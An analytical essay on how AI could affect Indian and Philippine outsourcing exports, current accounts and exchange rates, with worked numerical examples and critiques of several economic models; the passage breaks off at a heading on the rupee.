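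American companies' purchases of Indian software grew by about 11 percent in 2025–26, after growing 4.9 percent the year before. If AI were already cutting demand for Indian software, these purchases should have been among the first to fall. The Economist's *India's IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the industry, but reports that many graduates now have a harder time.

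Growth in India's total services exports has nonetheless slowed. It averaged 14 percent a year from 2022–23 to 2024–25 and was 8 percent in April–November 2025. In April–June 2026 it was 6.2 percent, with exports of $103.4 billion, according to the *Policy & Economic Report* of FIPI, an Indian petroleum industry body. These totals include travel and transport, so the slowdown alone is not evidence of an AI effect.

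### The Philippines since 2023

Philippine outsourcing revenue has also kept growing, but more slowly. Ammachchi reports growth of 9.2 percent in 2023 and 5 percent in 2025, with 5.3 percent forecast for 2026. Employment grew by 8.2 percent in 2023 and 4.4 percent in 2025, with 3.6 percent forecast for 2026. The gap between the two growth rates fell from 1.0 percentage points in 2023 to 0.6 in 2025 and widens to 1.7 only in the forecast, although Ammachchi describes a widening gap between revenue and jobs.

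The Straits Times gives job growth of 3.7 percent for 2025. Both figures can be right, because the industry as a whole added 80,000 jobs, an increase of 4.4 percent, while contact centres added 60,000 to reach 1.68 million, an increase of 3.7 percent. Contact centres, where AI agents pose the greatest threat to jobs, were still adding about 5,000 a month.

Headcounts may miss some lost work, because Philippine law lets an employer suspend staff for up to six months without dismissing them, a practice known as "floating status". Ammachchi cites allegations that TTEC, a company based in Texas, has placed at least 1,500 call-centre workers on floating status. Former employees told the labour department that the American phone company Verizon had ended its contract. But Concentrix has announced a site in Quezon City with 4,000 jobs, and Omega Healthcare plans to double its Philippine workforce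 to 5,000 by the end of 2026. These reports don't show whether Verizon left because of AI.

### Did AI raise Indian exports?

The most direct attempt to measure AI's effect is in India's *Economic Survey 2026*, the finance ministry's annual report on the economy. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups of services changed after the AI period began, a date it sets at July–September 2022. The treated group is software, business and financial services, which are presumed to be AI-intensive. The comparison group is travel, transport, insurance, communication and government services. The data are quarterly balance-of-payments figures from April–June 2017 to July–September 2025.

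In its usual form, such a model is:

ln(exports of service i in quarter t) = service effect + quarter effect + β × (treated × after) + error

The service effect accounts for permanent differences in size between services, such as software and travel. The quarter effect accounts for changes common to all services. β measures how much more exports of the treated services rose than exports of the others after the start date. The economists estimated β at 0.333. Because exports are in logarithms, this is a rise of e^0.333 − 1, or 39.5 percent, relative to the other services. The effect was about 44 percent for software and 67 percent for business services, and statistically insignificant for financial services. They also tested whether the two groups had been on different trends before the start date and found no sign of it.

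India's software exports grew faster before ChatGPT's release than after it. They rose by roughly 22 percent a year from 2020–21, when they were $100 billion for the full year, to July–September 2022, though the pandemic probably explains much of that growth because it pushed office work online. They then rose by about 10 percent a year, from $36.2 billion in that quarter to $47.3 billion in April–June 2025. Franziska Ohnsorge, a World Bank economist, credited the global AI boom for the industry's strength, and Dhanam Online's *India's software exports surge 30% after ChatGPT launch, but FDI lags behind* supports her claim with this later rise. The article's comparison starts too early, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and very few exporters could have been using generative AI for most of the first two quarters.

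The pandemic nearly stopped foreign travel in 2020 and 2021, which lowers the comparison group's "before" average and makes the AI effect look smaller than it was. Freight rates peaked around the start of the AI period and then fell, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. More recently, Mishra (2026), in *Services exports resilient despite tourism drag AI risks not imminent*, put growth in "modern" services at 16 percent in 2025–26 and the decline in traditional ones at 9 percent, with travel and transport both down. Even if AI had no effect at all, a 28 percent shortfall in the comparison group, for any reason, would still produce an estimate of 39.5 percent.

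The growth of capability centres, which are multinationals' own offices in India, is the most serious rival explanation. These centres sell services in the treated group and hardly any in the comparison group, so the model's estimate of AI's effect includes their growth. But the ten big contractors' share of exports began to fall after 2017–18, four years before ChatGPT. The largest estimated effect is in business services, which include the finance, legal and risk-management work that multinationals have been moving to these centres.

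The sample is also small. It has 272 observations, from eight services over 34 quarters, but the treatment varies only between two groups of services. One check is to rerun the model with every other possible choice of three treated services out of the eight. There are 56 choices, including the actual one, so even if the actual one gave the largest effect, chance alone would produce that result 1.8 percent of the time. This check therefore cannot reach the 1 percent significance that the Economic Survey reports.

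A rough alternative is to compare India's growth with the world's. Exports of services delivered over the internet, a wider category than software, have grown 45 percent in India since 2022 and 32 percent worldwide, according to the ING research that Huxiu cites. India's exports of these services therefore grew about 10 percent relative to the world's. This is not an estimate of AI's effect, because part of the worldwide growth may be due to AI, but it shows that much of India's growth came from a worldwide rise in demand.

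On the client side, another chapter of the Economic Survey, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, finds that employment in American professional, business and information services has responded less to economic growth since December 2022. The rest of the private sector shows no such lasting change. The chapter presents this as a structural shift, not as proof that AI caused it. Offshoring fits the two findings at least as well as AI does, because American companies that hired in Bengaluru instead of Chicago would produce the same shift and also raise Indian exports.

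The export estimate is good evidence that AI had not visibly reduced India's exposed exports by September 2025, but poor evidence that AI increased them.

### American restrictions

US legislation could reduce the same exports even without AI. The Halting International Relocation of Employment (HIRE) Act, which Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio introduced in September 2025, would put a 25 percent tax on payments that American companies make abroad for services used by American consumers. It would also stop companies from deducting those payments from taxable profit. A $100 invoice now costs a company that pays the 21 percent federal rate $79 after tax. Under the bill it could cost as much as $125, or 58 percent more, which would remove much of the wage advantage of many Indian and Philippine suppliers. The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee, and it appears to still be there. If Congress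 does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The Straits Times cites two other measures, the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America bill and proposals by the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, to bring call handling back to the United States. It adds that clients might postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. A fall in orders in 2027 could therefore be attributed to AI when American policy caused it, or the reverse. Exports to Europe would help to separate the two causes, because American rules do not apply there.

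### Forecasts

Optimists expect lower costs to increase trade greatly. The World Trade Organization estimates that AI could raise trade in digitally deliverable services by about 42 percent by 2040, according to the Economic Survey. Mishra, the chief economist of Axis Bank, attributes 0.8 percentage points of India's economic growth in 2025–26 to IT and business services and expects them to keep contributing. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* puts only 4.5 percent of jobs in developing economies at high risk of automation, against 14.2 percent in rich ones, according to Manila Bulletin's *World Bank* (2026). The lower figure is a poor guide to exporters' risk, because outsourced work is more like office work in rich countries than like most jobs in India. The report also names the Philippines among the economies most exposed to generative AI.

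The pessimists' published forecasts are mild. Capital Economics' *Services export boom has AI sting tail* calls the near-term outlook for Indian BPO bright but the industry particularly vulnerable to generative AI over the medium term. According to India Seatrade News' *'Advent of AI' may slow down growth of India's services export*, an earlier Economic Survey cited the firm's estimate that AI could lower India's service export growth by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year over the next decade. If exports would otherwise grow by 8 percent a year, growth 0.4 points lower would leave them about 4 percent smaller after ten years, or some $33 billion below the $910 billion they would otherwise reach. If the forecast instead means that growth drops by a further 0.4 points every year, they would be 19 percent smaller. Exports would remain above today's level in both cases. The Survey itself warns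 that AI could end up "hollowing out India's core value proposition" if the industry adapts too slowly, but it doesn't quantify that risk.

IBPAP's 2028 range of $43.3–50.5 billion for Philippine outsourcing revenue implies growth of 2.7 to 8.1 percent a year from 2025. Jobs would shrink by 0.9 percent a year at the bottom of the range and grow by 4 percent a year at the top. The old target of 2.5 million jobs would have required job growth of 9.6 percent a year, so the Straits Times sees the lower target partly as a correction of ambitious expectations.

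*PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) reports that IBPAP said growth would now depend less on headcount and more on the value each worker creates. IBPAP's forecasts do not show that shift. If its low revenue and headcount figures go together, and its high ones do too, revenue per worker in 2028 would be about $23,400 to $23,600. The target it abandoned also implied $23,600. IBPAP has lowered its forecast of how much work foreigners will buy but barely changed its forecast of revenue per worker. Even that would require revenue per worker to grow by nearly 4 percent a year from 2025, and it grew by less than 1 percent in both 2023 and 2025.

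### Data that would tell the forecasts apart

Total revenue is a late signal, because an increase in one term of the equation can hide a fall in another. Both camps expect prices to fall but disagree about the other terms, so lower prices alone will not show which forecast is right.

| Measure | If AI expands exports | If AI shrinks them |
|---|---|---|
| Work ordered by the same client after a price cut | Rises by a larger proportion than the price fell | Rises too little to make up for the price |
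| Indian BPO exports in 2026–27 | Growth resumes | A second flat year, or a fall |
| Capability centres | Parents send more work as AI saves hours | Revenue falls as staff leave |
| Philippine revenue per worker | Rises while jobs hold steady | Rises only because jobs disappear |
| Orders from Europe | Grow | Fall along with American orders |

The first measure is the most useful, but contractors keep it private in their renewal records. Governments could collect a substitute. In its annual survey, the Reserve Bank of India could break down exporters' sales by whether they have a foreign parent and whether they bill by the hour, by the result or at cost. The Philippine statistics office could count hours billed to foreign clients instead of people on the payroll, which would also help reveal workers on floating status.

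## How lost service sales reach the current account

A country that loses a service contract loses less foreign currency than the contract was worth, because it pays less abroad for software licences and foreign owners' profits. Laid-off staff also buy less imported fuel and fewer imported phones. Any new spending on foreign AI adds to the loss.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a country with a GDP of $500 billion, about the size of the Philippine economy, earns $40 billion a year from service exports exposed to AI. AI lowers the price of this work and replaces some of it, so these exports fall by 25 percent.

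| Step | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Fall in exposed service exports (25% of 40) | 10.0 |
| Imported inputs no longer bought (15% of the lost exports) | −1.5 |
| Profits no longer sent to foreign owners (10% of the lost exports) | −1.0 |
| *Income lost at home* | *7.5* |
| Imports that households and firms cut (a quarter of that income) | −1.9 |
| New payments abroad for AI | +0.4 |
| **Net foreign-exchange loss** | **6.0** |

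The net loss is 1.2 percent of GDP. If the country began with a current account deficit of 2 percent of GDP, it would now have one of 3.2 percent. As a formula:

net loss = X × d × (1 − i − p) × (1 − c) + A

Here X is exposed exports, d the percentage fall in those exports, i the share of imported inputs, p the share of profits sent abroad, c the share of lost income that would have been spent on imports, and A the new AI payments. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

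| Assumption | Central value | Net loss if halved | Net loss if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in exposed exports | 25% | $3.2 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Imports cut as income falls | 25% | $7.0 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Imported inputs | 15% | $6.6 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Profits sent abroad | 10% | $6.4 billion | $5.3 billion |
| AI payments | $0.4 billion | $5.8 billion | $6.4 billion |

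The size of the fall in exports matters most by a wide margin, and economists know least about it. The cut in household and business imports matters second most. Doubling the AI payments changes little, but these payments barely existed in 2022, so a doubling may greatly understate how much they could grow.

### Imported inputs

Economists measure the import content of an export with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry at home and abroad. The OECD's *Trade in Value Added* covers 81 economies from 1995 to 2022. Dinh (2026) used these data in *Enclaves and Absorption Constraints* to calculate that 91.6 percent of the value of India's computer-service exports in 2022 originated in India. Losing a dollar of these exports would therefore save about 8 cents of imports. For administrative and support services, which include call centres, the saving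 would be about 12 cents. The average import content, weighted by India's mix of software and business-process outsourcing exports, is roughly 9 percent, well below the 15 percent in the example.

These percentages include indirect imports, such as the foreign coal that a power station burns to light an office in Pune. They are also averages. A company that loses a tenth of its contracts may be unable to cancel a tenth of its licences until they expire, so the saving on imports could be smaller in the first year. On the other hand, the percentages leave out much of what Indian programmers at a client's site abroad spend there, because it is household spending and not an input cost of the industry.

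The import share of computer-service exports rose from 5.2 percent in 2018 to 8.4 percent in 2022. That was before generative AI, so the 2022 figure is of almost no use for estimating what exporters now pay for it.

### Profits of foreign owners

The OECD tables count a capability centre in Hyderabad as Indian, so the 91.6 percent includes its profits even when they belong to a bank in New York. Dinh estimates that workers received only 11 percent of the value added in Indian computer services in 2022, down from 26 percent in 2012. The rest went to owners, but the data do not separate Indian owners from foreign ones.

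The 11 percent figure looks too low, since large contractors such as TCS and Infosys spend more than half their revenue on staff. Dinh's tables also imply that computer services employ only about 2 million people, while the paper's text gives 7.5 million. The tables may therefore leave out some workers and their pay.

The way capability centres bill their parents allows a rough estimate instead. If a centre charges its costs plus 15 percent and pays 25 percent tax on the profit, a $115 invoice includes $15 of profit, of which the centre keeps $11.25, or about 10 percent of the invoice. Capability centres have roughly $100 billion in revenue and could account for up to 45 percent of India's software exports, so their after-tax profits would be around 4 percent of those exports. Foreign-owned outsourcers and foreign shareholders in the listed contractors would add to that, so a fair guess is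 that 5 percent of India's software exports goes to foreign owners as profit. The Philippine share is probably higher, because foreign-owned outsourcers such as Concentrix do so much of the work there. A breakdown of outsourcing revenue by owner would show whether it is.

When lost sales reduce a foreign-owned firm's profits, the country saves foreign currency only on the profits the owner would have taken abroad. Statisticians record a foreign owner's whole profit as primary income paid abroad, then enter whatever the owner leaves in the business as new foreign investment. If that retained profit disappears, the current account improves, but the investment inflow shrinks by the same amount, and the central bank has no more dollars than before.

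If imported inputs are 9 percent of export revenue and profits sent abroad are 5 percent, the example country's net loss rises from $6.0 billion to about $6.9 billion. India's exporters buy little abroad and many have Indian owners, which is good for the country while exports grow but leaves it with more of the loss when they fall.

### Imports that fall with income

The example assumes that lower imports offset a quarter of the $7.5 billion of income lost at home. A standard textbook calculation gives this result if, of each dollar of lost income, 15 cents would have gone on imports and 45 cents on saving and taxes. The remaining 40 cents would have gone to local shops and landlords, whose own income then falls, and the process repeats:

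fall in GDP = income lost ÷ (import share + saving and tax share) = 7.5 ÷ (0.15 + 0.45) = $12.5 billion

fall in imports = 0.15 × 12.5 = $1.9 billion

The economy would therefore shrink by 2.5 percent to save less than $2 billion of foreign currency. This is the most costly of the offsets, and a finance ministry is unlikely to welcome it because it would lose tax revenue. The calculation holds the exchange rate, investment and government spending constant. A depreciation would cut imports further, and companies that stopped building offices would order less foreign equipment.

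The offset also depends on whose income falls. A laid-off call-centre agent soon spends less on petrol, while a shareholder who loses a dividend may save less instead. Dinh calculates that each dollar of demand for Indian computer services generated 21 cents of labour income across the whole economy in 2022, compared with 39 cents for professional services. Even if the true figure is higher, this estimate suggests that part of the loss would reduce saving rather than imports. Indian computer services also buy less from local suppliers than the average industry does, so a fall in their sales would spread less to the rest of the economy.

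### Payments for AI

An Indian exporter that replaces some of its staff with foreign AI pays in dollars for work it used to pay for in rupees. Only two of the 257 AI models on sale worldwide in August 2026 came from India, according to Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026), and India used American and Chinese models for almost all of its AI work. A company that runs a Chinese model anyone can download may spend nothing abroad except on hardware, but most business users pay a foreign supplier.

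In the insurer's contract from the previous section, the Pune contractor charged $4,500 for each software change and spent $400 of it on AI. If the AI is foreign, India keeps $4,100 per change.

| | Before AI | After, 115 orders | After, 150 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | $600,000 | $517,500 | $675,000 |
| Payments for foreign AI | 0 | $46,000 | $60,000 |
| Foreign currency left | $600,000 | $471,500 | $615,000 |

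The AI payments raise India's loss from $82,500 to $128,500 if demand is weak, and use up four-fifths of its gain if demand is strong. The contractor needs 134 orders to restore its revenue, but India needs 147 to restore its foreign-currency income.

If the Manila call centre contractor runs the AI itself, it earns $400,000 more but pays all of it to the software maker, so the Philippines keeps $1.96 million either way. Recorded exports rise, but the country gains extra foreign currency only if the contractor can charge more than the AI costs.

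The example country's $0.4 billion of AI payments is only 1.3 percent of its remaining $30 billion of exports, whereas AI costs were 8.9 percent of the Pune contractor's price. If AI payments were 8.9 percent of all the remaining exports, they would total $2.7 billion, and the net loss would be $8.3 billion, or 1.7 percent of GDP. If they exceeded about $4.4 billion, they would outweigh all the offsets, and the country would lose more foreign currency than it lost in exports.

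No published statistic shows what India pays abroad for AI. The Reserve Bank of India (2026) put payments for all foreign services, from freight to consulting, at $69.1 billion in January–April 2026, about 5 percent more than a year earlier. A surge in AI payments is therefore unlikely unless other service imports shrank. These figures would also exclude some of the AI that Indian offices use, because a multinational can buy a licence at headquarters for its Indian capability centre. But pressure on contractors is rising, and Business Today's *Accenture's $29 Claude cap raises a question for Indian IT* (2026) describes companies rethinking their budgets and pricing as their AI bills grow.

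The Pioneer's *AI's hidden cost for India* compares AI to imported energy because the bill rises with use and foreign capital can hide it for years. The comparison is useful but incomplete, since India cannot drill enough oil to stop importing it, while Indian companies can switch to a cheaper or downloadable AI model within months.

Hardware is a much larger import. Data centres worth about $70 billion were under construction in India in November 2026, and HSBC economists estimated that 75 percent of such costs go on imports, according to IANS's *India's data centre investments and trade pacts can boost growth* (2026). That implies $52.5 billion of imported chips, servers, and cooling and electrical equipment over several years, about twice India's current account deficit in 2025–26. HSBC argues that the rupee need not weaken if foreign capital pays for the equipment and exports follow.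 That capital was not yet visible in the accounts for 2025–26, which showed net foreign direct investment of only $6.9 billion and portfolio outflows of $16.4 billion, according to the Reserve Bank of India (2026).

Most of this hardware should not be counted in the net foreign-exchange loss, because India would import it even if its call centres lost no clients. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* projects that the data centres will mainly serve customers overseas, so they should eventually earn service export revenue. India would keep the income from wages, land and electricity, but foreign owners would take the profits, and a 20-year tax holiday limits what the government can collect from them.

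### A model in which cheaper AI lowers external debt

Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality*, reached a more hopeful result by simulating a small open economy with two labour markets. Formal firms make goods that the country can trade, using machinery, workers and imported AI. Informal firms use only labour and sell only at home. Workers move freely between the two, and the country pays a higher interest rate when its external debt rises. The parameters describe a typical Latin American economy in which half the workforce is informal. Leaving out a small cost of adjusting investment, debt evolves as follows:

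next quarter's debt = (1 + interest rate) × debt + AI import bill − (formal output − formal goods consumed at home − investment)

The simulation lowers the world price of AI by 1 percent and tracks the economy for 20 quarters. The effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other as their relative cost changes. At an elasticity of 1.5, AI replaces some formal workers, who move to informal jobs. At 0.8, AI makes workers more useful and formal employment grows. External debt falls in both cases, by about twice as much at 0.8. The changes are tiny, as expected from a 1 percent change in the price of a minor input.

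Montes-Rojas and colleagues give two explanations for the fall in debt. In one passage, they say the AI import bill shrinks even when AI replaces workers. In others, they say formal output grows by more than enough to cover the bill. When the elasticity is 1.5, their equations support only the second explanation. If AI gets 1 percent cheaper, firms use about 1.5 percent more of it per worker, so spending on AI rises by about half a percent relative to the formal wage bill. The simulated wage bill also rises, so the AI bill must grow. Debt can fall only because formal output grows faster than the AI bill and domestic spending combined.

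That result assumes the country can sell any amount of formal output abroad at a fixed world price, so when AI gets cheaper its costs fall and it loses no customers. The model leaves out the American bank that replaces its Manila call centre with software and the Polish competitor whose costs also fall. The model's country also starts with net exports of formal goods just large enough to pay for AI and the interest on a small debt, so it has little to lose from a fall in export prices. The example country's remaining exposed exports, by contrast, are worth 75 times its AI payments, so a fall of about 0.013 percent in their price would cancel the saving from a 1 percent fall in the price of AI.

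Debt does not always fall in the model. Montes-Rojas and colleagues report that it rises if firms adopt more AI because managers prefer it, not because its price has fallen. They also warn that countries whose formal sectors expand only weakly could need more foreign finance for a time. An outsourcing firm that adopts AI because its clients insist on it may be closer to the first case.

The published equations are also inconsistent. In the household's budget, the variable for external debt is a source of income, as if it were a foreign asset, but in the debt equation it is something the country owes, so the debt equation does not follow from the budget. The interest-rate rule makes sense only if the variable is a debt, so this may be an error in the write-up. But if the simulation followed the household's budget, a fall in the variable would mean the country was running down its foreign assets.

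### Trade models with foreign competitors

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, includes the competition that the debt model leaves out. Its model links 45 industries in each of 76 economies, and buyers switch between countries as relative prices change. The study estimates each industry's productivity gain by multiplying the average gain on tasks where people use AI, set at 30 percent, by the share of the industry's tasks that AI can help with and by the expected rise in AI adoption over ten years. The model then calculates how prices, trade and real incomes adjust.

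In this model, AI raises India's annual growth in income per person by 0.4 to 1 percentage point, depending on the scenario, partly because the economists assume fast adoption there. Nearly 30 percent of India's exports are in the five most exposed sectors, which include finance, IT and professional services. In a separate experiment, one country at a time goes without AI while all the others adopt it. That country gets cheaper imports but loses sales to more productive rivals, and the median OECD country gains only about 0.03 points a year. Britain and Israel, which specialize in exposed services, lose about 0.2 points a year through weaker competitiveness.

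This shows the risk to exporters of ignoring AI, but it covers only one way of losing clients. An Indian contractor may adopt AI as fast as anyone and still lose a client that decides to run the software itself. Filippucci and colleagues say their calculations omit the return of customer service to rich countries. The calculations also leave out the cost of supplying AI and hold the employment rate and each country's trade deficit constant.

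| | Montes-Rojas and colleagues | Filippucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can rivals take foreign customers? | No | Yes |
| Can clients do the work themselves using AI? | No | No |
| Does the country pay for imported AI? | Yes | No |
| Can external debt rise? | Yes | No |

Global forecasts also don't show which countries will earn fewer dollars. The World Trade Organization projects that AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *WTO Says AI Could Lift Global Trade Nearly 40% by 2040*, but that is a world total. Even a country that gains in the OECD study could earn fewer dollars. If AI halves the price of Indian software work and foreigners buy 80 percent more of it, India's dollar earnings from that work fall by 10 percent. Its real income can still rise, because it produces more and its own companies get cheaper software.

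## How the exchange rate responds

In the example country, AI costs the economy $6.0 billion of foreign currency a year, or 1.2 percent of GDP. Residents still want the same imported fuel, phones and machinery, so the country must find the dollars elsewhere or import less. The central bank can sell reserves, foreigners can lend or invest more, or the currency can fall and domestic spending shrink until the gap closes. India did some of each in 2026.

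### Reserves and borrowed money

How long a country can sell reserves depends on how much it has to keep for emergencies. For a country with a floating currency, the IMF estimates the need like this:

reserves needed = 5% of exports + 5% of broad money + 30% of short-term foreign debt + 15% of other portfolio liabilities

Broad money is cash and bank deposits, and the last item is mostly longer-term bonds and shares that foreigners hold. Each term stands for a way dollars leave in a crisis: export income drops, residents move their savings abroad, lenders refuse to renew loans, and foreign investors sell. The IMF based the percentages on outflows in past crises and regards reserves of 100 to 150 percent of the total as adequate.

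Suppose the example country has exports of $115 billion, broad money of $350 billion, short-term foreign debt of $30 billion and other portfolio liabilities of $100 billion. It needs about $47 billion in reserves. If it holds $98 billion, as the Philippines did at the end of October 2026 according to Xinhua's *Philippine foreign reserves decline to 98 bln USD in October* (2026), it has about twice what it needs. If it sold $6 billion a year, its reserves would fall to 150 percent of the requirement in less than five years and to 100 percent in eight to nine years.

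The formula handles a permanent loss of exports badly because it estimates how much money could leave the country in one bad year and has no term for a lasting loss of income. When exports fall by $10 billion, the reserve requirement drops by $0.5 billion, so the country's reserves look slightly more adequate than before.

Borrowing has a similar limit. If the country borrowed $6 billion every year at 6.5 percent, and borrowed to pay the interest too, it would owe about $81 billion after ten years. Interest would then cost $5.3 billion a year, nearly doubling the original gap. Raising interest rates can attract foreign money without new government borrowing, but it slows the economy just as exporters are laying off staff.

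### How far the currency has to fall

Economists estimate the currency fall that closes a gap by dividing the gap by the current account's response to the real exchange rate:

required real depreciation (%) = current account gap (% of GDP) ÷ response (points of GDP per 1% depreciation)

If a 1 percent real depreciation improves the current account by 0.2 percent of GDP, the currency has to lose 6 percent in real terms to close a gap of 1.2 percent of GDP. The nominal fall has to be larger if prices rise faster at home than abroad. The IMF's *2026 External Sector Report* (2026) uses the same response of 0.2 in its standard scale for judging countries, where a current account gap of 4 percent of GDP corresponds to a currency that is 20 percent too strong or too weak.

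The response is smaller in countries that trade less. An older IMF method, which Lee, Milesi-Ferretti and colleagues described in *Exchange Rate Assessments* (2008), estimates it from trade shares. It assumes that a 1 percent real depreciation eventually raises export volumes by 0.71 percent and cuts import volumes by 0.92 percent. Each imported unit also costs 1 percent more, so the import bill rises by about 0.08 percent:

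response = 0.71 × exports ÷ GDP − 0.08 × imports ÷ GDP

The Philippines exported 23 percent of its GDP in 2025 and imported 34 percent, which gives a response of 0.14. India exports roughly a fifth of its GDP and imports a little under a quarter, which gives about 0.12. The last column of the table shows what happens if exposed service exports do not respond to the exchange rate.

| | Response (points of GDP) | Depreciation that closes a gap of 1.2% of GDP | The same, if exposed service exports do not respond |
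|---|---|---|---|
| Example country | 0.20 | 6% | 8% |
| Philippines | 0.14 | 9% | 13% |
| India | 0.12 | 10% | 14% |

These are long-run averages across many countries, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the levels. The response also takes years to build. Indian exporters invoice nearly three-quarters of their software sales in dollars, so a weaker rupee does not change what an American client pays until the two sides renegotiate. In the first year, most of the adjustment has to come from lower imports.

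The $6.0 billion gap is what remains after households and firms cut imports by an assumed $1.9 billion because they have less income. If the government spent enough to prevent that recession, the gap would be $7.9 billion, or 1.6 percent of GDP, and the currency would have to fall by 8 percent instead of 6, which would make imports more expensive for everyone.

### Can a cheaper currency save service exports?

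Past evidence, including the study of Indian service exports by Gajbhiye and colleagues, suggests that a depreciation can raise service exports. *The Real Exchange Rate and Export Growth* (Eichengreen and Gupta, 2012) compared goods with services across many countries and found that the real exchange rate affected service exports more than goods exports, with the largest effect on "modern" services such as software and business services. This may be because services use fewer imported inputs. A garment factory has to buy cloth and machines in dollars, while a software firm pays mostly local salaries, so a depreciation lowers nearly all of its costs in dollar terms.

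But the data for both studies end by 2022, when Indian software firms competed with other firms that paid wages. The estimates show how many clients move from firms in Kraków or Guadalajara to firms in Bengaluru when the rupee falls. They are weak evidence of how clients choose between a firm in Bengaluru and an AI program.

In the earlier example of the Manila call centre, a call costs the American phone company $3, and an AI agent can handle the easy ones for $1. If 15 percent of the centre's costs are in dollars, a 6 percent depreciation lowers the cost of a call by 15 cents, to $2.85. The peso would have to lose 78 percent of its value before a worker could match the AI agent's price. Philippine inflation would erase most of the gain from depreciation long before that, and the price of AI could fall further.

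A weaker Philippine peso still helps the country compete for calls that AI handles poorly, because a company that needs human agents can compare prices in Manila and Bogotá. A 5 percent discount might win some of that work. But if AI hurts every outsourcing country at once, their currencies may fall together, and none would gain a price advantage over the others.

The effect on dollar income depends on the price elasticity of demand, as it did when AI lowered the price of the work. If the contractor cuts its dollar price by the full 5 percent, its dollar revenue rises by about 2.6 percent if the elasticity is 1.5 and falls by about 2.5 percent if it is 0.5. The contractor could instead leave its dollar price unchanged and keep the extra pesos as profit. That might keep a struggling call centre open, but the Philippines would earn no additional dollars.

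Depreciation would improve the Philippine trade balance mainly outside the industry that AI damages, by making electronics, coconut oil and beach holidays cheaper for foreigners and imported cars more expensive for Filipinos. A country that earns most of its foreign income from one exposed service has fewer of these alternatives, so its currency has to fall further.

### An IMF model in which the dollar falls

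The IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about currencies. In its simulations, AI makes the dollar fall in real terms, most of all against the currencies of poorer countries. The reasoning starts with the Balassa-Samuelson effect, an old theory of why services such as haircuts cost more in rich countries.

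Some products, such as phones and software, trade at a world price. Haircuts and hospital care do not travel, so economists call them non-tradable. A worker who makes tradable products earns the world price times the amount produced per hour. Barbers could switch jobs, so barbershops have to match that wage:

price of a haircut = world price of tradables × (productivity in tradables ÷ productivity in haircuts)

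If factories become twice as productive, wages double throughout the economy. Barbers work no faster, so the price of a haircut doubles. The country becomes more expensive and its real exchange rate rises, which economists call the Balassa-Samuelson effect.

AI may raise productivity more in non-tradable sectors, such as schools, hospitals and offices, than in tradable ones, such as factories and farms. The relative price of non-tradables would then fall, and the real exchange rate would fall with it. Cerutti and colleagues use this inverse Balassa-Samuelson effect to explain the dollar's decline.

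One model divides the world economy into a non-tradable sector, a tradable sector and an AI-intensive sector, which is also traded and includes computers, telecommunications and finance. The gain in each sector depends on how many of its jobs are exposed to AI and how well prepared the region is to adopt it. In the optimistic scenario, output after ten years is 5.4 percent higher in the United States and 3.0 percent higher in emerging Asia. The dollar depreciates modestly, but this improves the American current account by more than additional AI investment worsens it.

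A rising peso would hurt a call centre in Manila by making its workers more expensive in dollars while AI was making their American competitors cheaper.

The mechanism does not fully explain the result, because the haircut equation depends on the difference in productivity gains between sectors within each country. Under the paper's assumptions, American productivity rises by about 4.4 percent in non-tradables and 4.2 percent in tradables, a difference of 0.2 points. In emerging Asia, the gains are about 1.7 and 1.3 percent, a difference of 0.4 points. The equation alone would lower emerging Asia's price level slightly more than America's, and the dollar would rise a little against Asian currencies. The simulated fall in the dollar must come mostly from other parts of the model. One possible reason is that American companies produce more of their own varieties of goods and have to cut prices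 to sell them abroad.

The model also leaves out what matters most to an outsourcing country, including unemployment and foreign-owned companies. Cerutti and colleagues did not design it to study which workers AI replaces. AI raises productivity in every region, but the model does not include cases such as an American bank closing its call centre in Manila. It does make one pessimistic assumption about exposed exports, setting the elasticity of demand between countries at 0.6 for AI-intensive products, compared with 1.5 for other traded goods. At 0.6, a 5 percent price cut raises orders by about 3 percent and lowers revenue by about 2 percent. A weaker currency would then reduce dollar income from these products, which contradicts what Eichengreen and Gupta found for modern services. If they are right about work that people still do, the elasticity for the whole industry could lie anywhere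 between the model's assumption and their finding, depending on how much of the work software can take over.

### Investors can move first

Demand for a currency comes from foreign investment as well as trade. Foreigners who own Indian shares or Philippine bonds can sell them on any working day, and they sell based on what they expect to happen.

Suppose investors learn today that the example country's service exports will fall by a quarter in three years, and that its currency will then have to be 6 percent lower. Anyone who holds its local-currency bonds until then will lose 6 percent when converting the money back into dollars. Investors will accept this only if the bonds pay about 2 percentage points more a year. Otherwise they will sell until the currency has fallen so far that little of the expected loss remains. Most of the fall could therefore happen before any clients leave. If the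 forecast turns out to be wrong, the currency will recover, but importers will have paid higher prices in the meantime.

Expectations also affect the exchange rate through shares. A share in Infosys is a claim on the company's profits for decades to come, so its price can drop sharply while current orders are still growing. A foreign fund that sells the share receives rupees and usually exchanges them for dollars, which pushes the rupee down.

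Foreign investors sold about $29 billion more in Indian shares than they bought in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters figures cited in *印度：全球第一个被人工智能做空的国家？* (Zhu, 2026). The Nifty IT index of Indian technology companies also fell sharply in those months. The title asks whether India is the first country that AI has "shorted", meaning that investors have bet against it. Zhu calls the label an exaggeration, since India also has large banks, drug makers and energy companies, and argues that investors were placing less value on the outsourcing industry's old way of growing by adding staff. The $29 billion covers shares in every industry, so it does not show how much of the selling had to do with AI.

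### The rupee

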